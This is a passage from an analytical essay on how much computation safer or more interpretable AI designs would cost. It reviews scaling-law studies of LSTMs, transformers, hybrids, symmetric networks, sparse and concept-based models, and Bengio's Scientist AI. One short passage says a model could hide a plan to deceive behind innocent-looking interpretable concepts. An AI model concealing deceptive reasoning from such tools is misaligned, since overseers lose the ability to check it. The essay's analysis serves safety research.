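All this counts against the premise that human structure makes a design scale worse, but it is only weak evidence that safer designs will scale well. Convolution and physical symmetries help because they build in facts about the problem, which leaves the network less to discover. Requiring a system to reason in steps people can read doesn't build in any fact about chemistry or software, and it might not save any computation.

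### Language models, the disputed case

Language models, trained with enormous amounts of computation, replaced systems that depended on hand-written grammars and rules. They look like the bitter lesson's greatest success, unless one counts the human knowledge in their training text, as Rogers does.

Rogers finds further evidence of this dependence in the experiments developers now run to select training text that raises scores on particular benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now supply hundreds of examples of each pattern. Rogers also thinks synthetic text can teach a model the form of a good summary but can't supply new facts to put in it. This seems right, except in fields like mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers.

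Rogers quotes *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which Sutton left open whether language models fit the lesson. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would then be an example of the lesson's losing methods.

Patel replied that the two approaches need not compete, because a model could start from human text and then learn from experience. Models trained roughly this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later models have far surpassed that standard. Sutton granted that starting with human knowledge is not bad in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this happens because people get locked into the approach they began with.

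Starting with human knowledge does not always trap researchers. Stockfish started as a program full of handcrafted chess knowledge, and after its developers added a learned component, it overtook the rival that had started from scratch. AlphaGo started from human games and beat the best players in the world before its successors stopped using those games. In both cases, the early reliance on human knowledge doesn't seem to have trapped the developers, who abandoned it once they had something better. Human text could likewise become a smaller and smaller part of what language models learn from.

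In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Andrew Trask objects to Sutton on the grounds that relearning what human text already contains would take too much computation. That text holds the results of billions of years of evolution and a long cultural history. Trask estimates that relearning all this from first principles might take more than 10^50 operations, counting the neural activity of every organism that contributed, whereas current models use around 10^26. If training computation kept growing fourfold a year, closing that gap, a factor of 10^24, would take about forty years.

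The estimate is more useful as a reminder that human data is extremely valuable than as a forecast. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence and presumably did it very inefficiently. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go without repeating evolution, although it did have a perfect simulator of the game that took very little compute to run. The position Trask criticizes is also more extreme than Sutton's. Sutton told Patel that a system could accept prior knowledge from people as long as it had a goal to check that knowledge against.

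Trask also disputes that human data is running out. He estimates that leading models are trained on 100 to 200 terabytes of data, and that the world has digitised about 180 zettabytes, roughly a billion times more, most of it privately held. A great deal of that must be video and machine logs, so the usable amount is surely far smaller. But if hospitals and companies could share their data without losing control of it, the human-knowledge route could still produce much more progress.

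In language, the transformer also beat other scalable learning methods. Earlier translation systems used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, or convolutional ones. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017. Its abstract, which Yousefi and Collins use as a worked example, reports better translations and much shorter training, partly because the new design ran more easily in parallel. As with Stockfish, a good fit with existing hardware helped decide between methods that all learned from data, so a different kind of chip might have favoured a different method.

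### Two attempts to go beyond anecdotes

Yousefi and Collins tried to measure whether computer-vision researchers had absorbed the bitter lesson. They sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, the field's leading conference, between 2005 and 2024. Three language models scored each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as how much the method relied on learning rather than hand engineering and how well it would scale with computation. Yousefi and Collins then compared the scores with citation counts.

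Average scores for learning and for scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search over hand-made heuristics did not rise similarly. In 2015 the total score accounted for 17 percent of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), and each extra point out of 50 went with about 15 percent more citations. The relationship was weak or absent in most years before then and has been erratic since. It vanished in 2021, and in 2024 the score accounted for 9 percent of the variation.

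The three models agreed reasonably well on four of the five questions, but no human experts checked their answers. The models had presumably also learned from their training data which methods eventually won, which could have biased their scoring of a 2006 abstract. Their instructions counted gradient descent as a form of search, which makes the search score less informative, because nearly all deep learning uses gradient descent. Citations measure what other researchers found useful or fashionable, which is not the same as what worked best.

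The study is decent evidence that vision researchers moved towards scalable methods, but weak evidence about why. Its scores also don't distinguish between scalable methods. A convolutional network and a vision transformer would both score highly, and the choice between two such designs is the one a safety actor might hope to influence.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) comes closer to that choice. It reviews 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs (networks of nodes and links), time series, images, molecules and proteins, and examines whether general language models have replaced designs that build in the structure of the data. It distinguishes between a model that can describe a structural property, one whose input preserves it, one that computes with it, and one that can learn it efficiently. A language model may correctly explain that the order in which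 a graph's nodes are listed is irrelevant, and then change its answer when the order changes.

The review finds that language models are competitive in some settings, such as when there are only a handful of labelled examples, but not that they have generally replaced specialised designs. The best evidence comes from experiments that remove or vary one component. In one, researchers removed the language model from three forecasting systems built around language models. Across 13 datasets, the stripped-down versions did better in most comparisons and needed up to a thousand times less computing time. In another, researchers kept the graph, the task and the model fixed and changed only how they wrote the graph as text. Accuracy changed by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task.

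Rezaee also finds that specialisation tends to move rather than disappear. Protein researchers first trained language models on plain sequences of amino acids, found that this was not enough, and added symbols that encode the protein's three-dimensional shape. Researchers working on tables and on molecules independently made similar changes. The best counterexample is MoLFormer, a model trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as text, which beat several graph-based designs without any explicit graph structure. At that scale, data and computation made up for the missing knowledge, at least on some tasks.

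These findings do not refute Sutton, because many of the specialised systems that beat language models are neural networks trained on large datasets. One of the strongest, TabPFN, has little built-in knowledge of tables and instead learns from a vast number of artificial tables. The review is better evidence against the idea that one paradigm wins everywhere. Different scalable methods lead on different kinds of data, and some of them include structure designed by humans.

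Rezaee looked for studies that scale a language model alongside a matched specialised design and track the gap between them, and found none. A falling error for the language model doesn't show that it is catching up, because the specialised design may be improving just as fast. In the physical sciences, where such a comparison exists, networks with built-in symmetry kept their advantage as they grew.

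Rezaee, the review's only author, screened the papers alone, and 40 percent of the sources are preprints with no confirmed peer-reviewed venue. Rezaee graded the 43 studies that matter most to the review's conclusions and found that 86 percent did not report enough to judge whether the competing approaches had equal computing budgets. Some of the tested language models are several generations old, so their raw scores are weak evidence about current models. The experiments that remove a component should remain more useful, since they show which components contributed to a particular system's performance.

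### What the chosen cases leave out

Sutton picked his examples after he knew how they had turned out. Nielsen points out that nobody builds a pocket calculator or an operating system by training a neural network to behave like one. Better algorithms from human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large whole numbers. If we exclude these examples because they aren't AI problems, and "AI" means whatever problems people failed to solve by understanding them, then we should expect understanding to have a poor record in AI.

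The chosen cases are also unusual in that, as Breunig notes, their goals were all easy to measure, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly. Search and learning need a target of that kind, and the cases don't show how well these methods do without one. This matters for safety, which is notoriously hard to measure.

The histories also leave out methods that used a lot of computation and failed. Four successes would be stronger evidence for the bitter lesson if researchers had scaled up five methods than if they had scaled up a hundred. Nobody has compiled a list of the failures, and doing so would be hard because a method can look like a failure when people merely stopped scaling it. One forum writer thinks this happened to generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a second network that tries to spot its fakes. He says they never reached a limit,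 but the few people able to scale them moved on to other things while others scaled the rival diffusion models, and the field then concluded that the older method did not work at scale. This is one observer's recollection, but if he is right, the record of which methods scale partly reflects who happened to be working on what.

Even a well-documented success can be hard to attribute to scale or to design. Meta's Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a high level in 2022, combined a language model with heavy search and several hand-assembled parts. The same forum writer counted it as a success for scale, because its components would have been among the largest networks in the world a few years earlier. Another member considered it at least as much a success for clever design. He added that both theories could easily explain the result without having had to predict it.

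The most serious gap in these cases, for the strategic argument, is that nobody chose a design because it was safer. The chess researchers who lost to Deep Blue preferred human-like programs, and their preference made no difference. But they held it for intellectual reasons, they had no say over what IBM built, and nobody would have paid for a weaker program because it was easier to understand. A government that could restrict training, or a laboratory willing to use three times as much compute for a safer design, would be in a very different position, and the history of chess, speech and vision contains no example of either.

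## Controlled comparisons of how designs scale

In chess, speech and vision, the rival methods came from different teams with different budgets and hardware, so it is hard to tell how much of each winner's lead came from its design. Some researchers now compare designs directly by training several on the same data at several sizes and measuring how fast each improves. A safety actor has very little choice if one design's lead over all the others keeps growing with computation, but if many designs stay within a small constant factor of one another, choosing a safer one might mean a delay of only a few months.

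### How researchers compare scaling laws

The researchers first fix everything they can apart from the design, including the training text and the way they cut it into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They then train a ladder of models of each design, from small to large, and fit a scaling law to each ladder. Some teams take the lowest loss that a design reached at each budget and fit a curve in computation alone. Others vary model size and data separately and fit

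L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is again the floor. If a developer splits each budget between N and D in the best way, the loss above the floor falls as a power of computation with exponent αβ/(α + β).

The next step is to ask how much computation each design needs to reach the same loss. Suppose two designs share a floor, and their reducible losses are A1·C^(−a1) for the better one and A2·C^(−a2) for the worse one. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute penalty of the worse design:

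k = (A2/A1)^(1/a2) · C^(a1/a2 − 1)

where C is the computation the better design uses. The second factor is 1 when the exponents are equal, which leaves a fixed penalty, and it grows with C when a1 is larger than a2.

A design may look bad in a comparison because the researchers used settings that suit its rival. The same design's score can also vary slightly each time researchers train it from a new random start. Research teams handle these problems differently, which accounts for some of their disagreements.

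### A gap that grew with scale

Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate (how large each training adjustment is) separately for each design.

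With a floor of 1.9 for both, the fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to bring the loss down to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5 above the floor. An earlier version of the paper gave about 6 and 26 at the same thresholds, so the pattern held when the experiments were revised. By the penalty formula, the gap grows roughly as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation.

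The paper also gives a 77-fold advantage at the computation levels of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. This figure is an extrapolation, and the paper does not show the calculation. It seems to come from the method that Gundlach and colleagues use for other years. They estimate the amount of computation for a given year from a trend in which the computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold annually, then calculate the gap between the fitted curves at that amount.

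By a rough calculation from the published fits, the modern transformer reaches a 77-fold advantage at about 6 × 10^17 operations, and an LSTM would need about 5 × 10^19 to match it. The largest LSTM in the experiments used only about 10^17, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 77-fold estimate therefore requires extending the LSTM's curve to several hundred times the compute of that largest run. It is at least in line with earlier estimates by other groups, of 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold.

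Extrapolations like this are very sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the algorithmic changes they consider together made training about 3,360 times more efficient by 2023, relative to an LSTM. When they widen or narrow the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the estimate ranges from 485 to 35,860. Efficiency seems to have improved, but the true gain could be about seven times smaller or eleven times larger than the main estimate.

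If LSTMs had turned out to be easier to align, a safety actor who wanted to keep them would have faced a penalty that grew with scale. Someone who compared the designs only at the smallest scale would have badly underestimated that penalty. Anyone who measures the penalty for a safer design on small models could make the same mistake.

The transformers of 2017 and today differ much less in how they scale. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer with four later improvements reversed, and its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Restoring all four made training only 1.33 times as efficient, although multiplying their separately measured effects predicted 3.55 times. Changing the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters, also made little difference to the exponent.

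### Small differences among modern designs

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many proposed changes to the transformer in larger models and also found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of the changes that did help were either minor or had been developed in the same codebase the study used, which suggests that some published gains depended on details of the original software.

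Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison with 19 mostly newer changes. They tested each change in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and averaged the model's scores on 12 tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning. They also trained the unmodified model three times to see how much scores vary by chance, and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

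Six changes beat the unmodified model by more than twice that amount. Running 19 tests should produce a few lucky results, however, and only two improvements remained after a correction for this. The better one raised the average from 48.3 to 49.2 percent. The other rearranged the steps that keep a network's internal numbers in range. At 3 billion parameters, its training broke down at about the same point from each of three random starts.

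At 1.2 billion parameters, 15 of the 19 modified models scored within about one percentage point of the unmodified transformer, above or below. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to invent a better transformer, but a developer who wants to alter one for other reasons could apparently change any one of many parts without losing much performance.

One of the exceptions changed attention, the step in which a transformer computes how much weight to give each earlier token. These weights normally must add up to one, and a version without this constraint scored 16 points lower. All 19 changes kept the overall transformer design, so the result provides little evidence about moving to a different paradigm.

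Zhao and colleagues used only two model sizes and fitted no scaling laws, so their experiment cannot show whether the differences are fixed or growing. Seven apparent improvements completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all stayed ahead of the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Most of these leads were larger than at 1.2 billion, which could mean the gap is widening. But the team trained the unmodified model only once at the larger size, and a single unlucky run would make all seven look better.

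*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger departure from the transformer. Attention lets a transformer look back at any earlier token, but the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. A modern recurrent layer instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. It needs less computation on long texts and is better at tracking something that changes step by step, but it is worse at recalling exact details. The paper compared a transformer, a purely recurrent design, and a mixture with three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

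They trained each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, with five amounts of data at each size. When they fitted all the numbers in the scaling law freely, the uncertainty intervals overlapped too much to distinguish the three designs' exponents. They then fixed the exponents α and β at 0.22 for every design and fitted only the constants. The one clear difference was in B, the constant that governs the effect of data, which was 83.7 for the mixture and 94.9 for the transformer. With an exponent of 0.22, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as much text to reduce the data term to the same value (1.134^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.77).

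A much larger training run supports this. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mixture and compared it with Olmo 3, an existing transformer of similar size with a nearly identical training recipe. The mixture reached the same loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, with 49 percent fewer. The transformer therefore needed about 1.5 times as many tokens to match the mixture on web text and about twice as many to match it on MMLU. The small-scale formula had predicted the mixture's final loss to within 0.3 percent.

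It is less clear whether this penalty grows with scale, because a fixed penalty fits the evidence about as well as a growing one. The free fits project that the mixture's advantage will widen with scale, but at 10^22 operations the projected difference in loss is 0.042 in the mixture's favour, with an interval from 0.14 in its favour to 0.06 against it.

The mixture also appeals to companies because it is cheaper to run. Each recurrent layer needs about 1 megabyte of working memory, compared with 16 for the kind of attention layer it replaces. Large mixtures such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear are already available. If the pure transformer turned out to be the safer design, its supporters would have to argue against savings in both training and use.

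### Whether a design can change the exponent

Researchers have usually assumed that changing the architecture affects only the constants. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, dispute this. A transformer is a stack of blocks through which every token passes in turn, and the team tested three ways of getting more out of the stack:

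- Model growth starts training with a shallower stack and adds copies of the middle blocks partway through.
- Recursion, or looping, sends tokens through the same blocks more than once, so that the model performs more steps without storing more parameters.
- A "boundary operator" rescales the signal between groups of blocks and mixes an early version of the input back in, so that later blocks still have an effect.

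The researchers tuned each design separately and trained a series of models of each, using from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. To match a model that used both growth and the boundary operator, the standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much computation at 10^18 operations and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. For the boundary operator alone, the ratio rose from 1.12 to 1.25.

Recursion by itself did not improve the exponent. A looped model needed 1.08 times the computation of an otherwise identical model with separate weights at 10^18 operations, and 1.06 times at 10^20, so sharing weights increased the computation needed by a roughly constant factor. Looping was useful for growing a model without adding parameters. A model that increased its number of loops during training kept the better exponent, and a standard transformer needed 1.36 times as much computation as this model at 10^20 operations.

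In the paper, a 7.4-billion-parameter model with growth slightly outscored the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on a set of benchmarks called CORE. It used 1.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly a twentieth of GPT-3's 2.3 × 10^22. But the two models learned from different text, and the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. Chen and colleagues call the gap "indicative rather than a controlled comparison".

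They estimate a 1.8-fold saving at that budget over a standard transformer trained on the same data. Even this figure compares a real run of the new design with an extrapolated curve for the old one. At 10^25 operations they project a 2.7-fold saving, which would be worth having but is far smaller than the gap between the transformer and the LSTM.

Recursion was more useful when data was scarce. The team trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, and the best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. Adding loops used 2.2 times less computation to match the best result from enlarging a carefully tuned model. If human text runs short, developers will have a stronger reason to use recursion, which also lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

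The studies disagree less about exponents than they seem to. All three comparisons show a difference of about 4 percent, though one team reports an improvement, another a near tie, and the third cannot tell. In the first, the penalty rises from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in computation, which implies an exponent about 4 percent larger. Gundlach and colleagues find exponents of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the retro one, and count that as almost no difference. The free fits for *Olmo Hybrid* imply exponents for computation of 0.115 for the transformer and 0.111 for the mixture, which favours the transformer, but the intervals are too wide to show whether the difference is real.

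Tuning can affect the results at this level of precision. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator model with settings that suited the standard transformer, its better exponent disappeared. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used the same settings for every design, because tuning each one separately would have introduced another difference between them. Their approach tests whether a change works in an existing system without retuning, while separate tuning tests what the change could achieve with settings chosen for it.

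A new, safer design is likely to do badly on the drop-in test even if it is good. Engineers have spent years finding settings for the standard transformer, so part of any measured penalty may reflect how little work has gone into the alternative. The same doubt applies to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

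### What the penalties amount to in time

If budgets grow fourfold a year, as in the earlier calculation of lags, the measured penalties translate into these delays for the less efficient design:

| Less efficient design | Compared with | Penalty | Does it grow? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | Transformer | 7.9, then 29 | Yes, fast | 18 months, then 29 |
| Transformer (Merrill and colleagues) | Mixture with recurrent layers | 1.5 to 2 | Unclear | 4 to 6 months |
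| Standard transformer (Chen and colleagues) | Transformer with growth and boundary operator | 1.55 at 10^20 operations | Yes, slowly | 4 months |

If the fitted exponents hold, the LSTM's delay would lengthen by nearly five months every year, while the standard transformer's delay relative to the growing transformer would lengthen by only about two weeks. Only the LSTM's delay would become long enough to rule out a design within a few years.

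A safety actor seems to have some room to choose among recent designs. A team with a year's lead could use the less efficient design in either of the last two rows and remain ahead. But a developer who refused both recurrent layers and model growth might be less efficient by a factor of about 2.4, equivalent to a delay of seven or eight months, if the two effects multiplied. Experience with the retro transformer suggests that the combined penalty would be smaller, because improvements tend to overlap.

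This weakens the claim that the single most scalable method must win. The transformer makes far better use of added computation than the LSTM, but the differences among the transformer's successors are small enough that a better chip, a better dataset or a slightly larger budget could make up for them. However, all of these designs learn from text by predicting the next token, so the experiments do not measure the disadvantage of moving to something like Sutton's continually learning system. That disadvantage might be far larger.

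### A direct test of built-in symmetry

Sutton's essay lists symmetries among the ideas that researchers should stop building into their systems. Physics offers a clean test because its symmetries are known exactly. When a whole scene rotates, the correct prediction rotates with it. An equivariant network has this property by construction, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples. For AlphaFold 3, a prominent protein-structure model, the developers chose an ordinary network.

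*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one on simulated collisions between solid objects. The networks received two moments of a scene and had to predict the next. The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary one's over budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. The fitted exponents were 0.268 for the ordinary network and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping intervals, so the ratio between their errors looks fixed.

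With an exponent of 0.268, the ordinary network would need about 13 times the computation to halve its error and match the equivariant network (2^(1/0.268) ≈ 13). This figure is a theoretical count of operations. The equivariant network's software used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same nominal count could differ tenfold in training time. In practice, much of the advantage might disappear until someone wrote better software.

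Part of the result supports Sutton. When data was scarce, the equivariant network did much better than the ordinary one, but Brehmer and colleagues closed the gap by training the ordinary network on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples. It then learned the symmetry from data, though it needed thousands of passes. Both networks still contained human knowledge, because the team built in the fact that solid objects keep their shape, which improved performance substantially.

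A year later, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, got a stronger result on a different problem, predicting the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Using up to 34 million training examples, they compared an ordinary network with three that build in symmetry to different degrees. The scaling exponents improved as the designs represented symmetry more fully, whether compute was measured in operations or hours, so the ordinary network fell further behind as compute increased. Rewarding a network for respecting the symmetry during training did not bring the same benefit as building it in.

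The four designs differed in other ways too, and the exact exponents may depend on setting the floor at zero. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also varied the level of detail within a single equivariant design, and the exponent improved there as well, which makes symmetry a more convincing explanation. They left out ordinary transformers because training became unstable. This omission could be one reason their exponents differed when those in the collision experiment did not.

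Neither experiment shows the pattern Sutton describes, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and then holds a system back. The advantage stayed about level in one experiment and widened in the other. Both used small budgets, so it could still reverse at larger ones. But they are measured counterexamples to the premise that human structure always makes a design scale worse, whereas Kyle Cranmer's remarks about particle physics were only a practitioner's impression. Finding out whether a particular safety feature behaves like a physical symmetry would require running the same kind of ladder.

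### What error on text does not measure

Most of these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. Chen and colleagues fitted their curves to runs of at most 10^20 operations, while the largest language models of 2024 used about 10^25. Extrapolating over a factor of 100,000 may work, and the small-scale formula for *Olmo Hybrid* predicted the loss of a 32-billion-parameter transformer to within 1.7 percent. But the design that broke down at 3 billion parameters had trained well at 1.2 billion, and its earlier scores showed no sign of trouble.

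Loss is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, one modified model scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks than the unmodified model, though its loss was only 2.4 percent higher. Another scored 6 points lower with a loss 3 percent higher. Ranking the designs by loss would have placed both near the unmodified model. This mismatch occurred mostly with changes to how attention combines information. For other changes, loss and scores moved together. Still, a safety actor told that a design is "only 3 percent" worse should ask what the 3 percent measures.

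The comparisons mostly stop before the reinforcement learning that turns a text predictor into a reasoning system or an agent. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more training computation. That is several times larger than the penalty between any two modern designs in the table. A design that is slightly worse at predicting text could lead after reinforcement learning, or fall much further behind.

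None of these experiments measures alignability. Two designs can have the same loss even if one reasons in text that people can check and the other does the same steps in numbers that nobody can read. A safety actor can use the scaling laws to estimate roughly how much more compute one modern design would need than another to reach the same loss, but not to decide which one to choose.

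## What it costs to build in transparency or safety

Researchers have barely tested the premise that designs made for safety scale worse, because the teams that compared transformers, mixtures and symmetric networks were all looking for better performance. Two other groups have traded some efficiency for language models that are easier to interpret, and have published how much they lost. So far, only arguments support Scientist AI and cognitive emulation, two more ambitious proposals.

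### Removing most of the connections

An ordinary neural network is hard to read partly because each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed most of the connections. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

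The team trained the models on Python code. To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do each one. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the restriction) with a similar loss. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections.

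The team also used a circuit to predict a new failure, which few explanations of neural networks are good enough to do. One model kept track of nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and mislead the model. Long lists did mislead it, as well as dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. If compute budgets grow fourfold a year, the lag formula gives a delay of 3.3 years for a hundredfold penalty and five years for a thousandfold one. A team with a year's lead would lose it in either case, and its model would still need more computation for every answer.

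Part of the penalty comes from today's chips. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip, and scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of the fast units. Gao and colleagues wrote faster routines for sparse models but could not yet use them in training. Better software should therefore reduce the penalty. They doubt that anything will remove it entirely, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, and they expect such models will probably never reach frontier capabilities.

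They did not fit a scaling law to the penalty, so whether it grows with scale is unclear. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and more readable, but they struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, describes both the penalty and the size limit as unsolved. Researchers have made more progress on reading the small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

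Sparsity can also save computation. In *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), which covers training on limited text, sparse models match the accuracy of dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. Those researchers could choose whatever degree of sparsity made the best use of computation, whereas Gao and colleagues chose theirs for readability. Fewer operations may also not save time on a chip built for dense blocks. Still, sparsity can apparently either save computation or waste a great deal of it, so a general rule about built-in structure is of little help in predicting how much computation a model will need.

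### An interpretable model with 8 billion parameters

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) constrain a much smaller part of the network. They trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. A diffusion language model learns by filling in blanked-out tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

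Steerling is mostly a fairly ordinary transformer, but just before the output, a "concept module" rewrites the transformer's internal state as a sum of three parts. The first comes from about 33,000 concepts with human labels, such as "legal" or "apology". The second comes from concepts the model discovers during training, about 100,000 of them according to the developer's announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). The third is whatever remains. Because the output step is linear, each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of contributions from these parts, and an operator can turn a concept up or down to change what the model writes.

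The module takes up 89 percent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only about 4 percent at 8 billion, because the list of concepts stays fixed while the transformer grows. If the only drawback were 4 percent more computation, the lag would be about ten days. This estimate leaves out the work of labelling more than a trillion tokens with concepts, and any harm the module does to the model's predictions.

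To measure that harm, the team trained diffusion models and standard next-token models, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had reported nearly parallel scaling lines in earlier experiments and called interpretability a "fixed tax". In the newer fits, which have no floor, adding the module raises the exponent from 0.060 to 0.070 for standard models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for diffusion models.

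Madsen and colleagues warn against taking the fits literally, which would mean that the interpretable models scale better. The smallest interpretable models consist mostly of a concept library that they are too small to use well, so they start out unusually bad and then seem to improve fast. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small fixed penalty, but the same distortion could also hide a penalty that grows slowly. Oddly, the estimated floor also drops from 1.86 for standard models to 1.19 with the module, although it is supposed to reflect the unpredictability of the text, which is the same in both cases.

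Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. With an exponent of 0.072, closing even this small gap would take about 1.8 times the computation, or five months of growth in computing budgets. The experiments are therefore too coarse to distinguish a delay of ten days from one of several months. They do rule out a compute penalty like that of weight sparsity, since a hundredfold penalty would have raised the loss by more than a quarter.

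At full size, the published comparison is between Steerling and other groups' open models of similar size. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of theirs, though they used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a respectable result, but the models also differ in data and design, so the comparison does not isolate the module's effect on performance.

The model also became easier to interpret with scale, at least on the developers' own four measures. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect concepts more accurately and separate them better, while more training text brings each concept closer to the meaning of its label. In Steerling, about 88 percent of the contribution to each word's score passes through concepts, slightly less than predicted from the small models.

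That percentage includes the concepts the model discovered on its own, which have no human labels. The module also explains only the last step. One forum writer, in a post also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to produce the right concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. That is too strong for the output, since the concepts are part of the sum that determines each word. But the sum does not show why the underlying transformer activated a concept, and a plan to deceive someone could form in the transformer and appear in the concepts as a series of innocent topics.

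*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that transparency and scalability can be compatible. Steerling supports this for a shallow kind of transparency. Weight sparsity makes far more of the computation readable but requires far more compute. The extra compute needed may therefore depend mainly on how much of the computation people want to read, though this generalises from only two designs.

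### Scientist AI and the promise of convergence

Bengio's argument that Scientist AI will scale is mathematical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent version. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true.

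The Predictor would learn from text that has first been sorted. Direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code would be treated as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. If a company claims that its drug works, the Predictor would take as fact only that the company made the claim, and would estimate from all the evidence whether the drug works. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, this should stop the Predictor from learning to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving people who appear in ordinary text.

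The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and the data. These determine the right answer to each question, though it usually can't be computed exactly. Extra computation should bring the Predictor closer to the target in two ways. Longer training improves its immediate answers. For a hard question, a second component called the Explainer can also generate intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor can evaluate each one and average over several sketches.

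A closer approximation to the posterior would also make the system more useful as a guardrail. Suppose the guardrail must block any action with more than a 5 percent chance of causing harm, and the Predictor's estimates are almost always within 3 percentage points of the posterior. To be safe, the guardrail has to block everything rated above 2 percent. If more computation shrinks the error to half a percentage point, it can allow anything rated up to 4.5 percent, so it blocks fewer harmless actions without accepting more risk. This helps explain the claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that more computation makes the answers better and more trustworthy.

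But a method that converges to the right answer may do so too slowly to be competitive. In a scaling law, any positive exponent gives convergence, but with an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation would remove only about 2 percent of the remaining error. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave corrections for finite data and computation out of their results. The posterior itself could also be wrong about a danger that the data barely cover, and more computation would not fix that.

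Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

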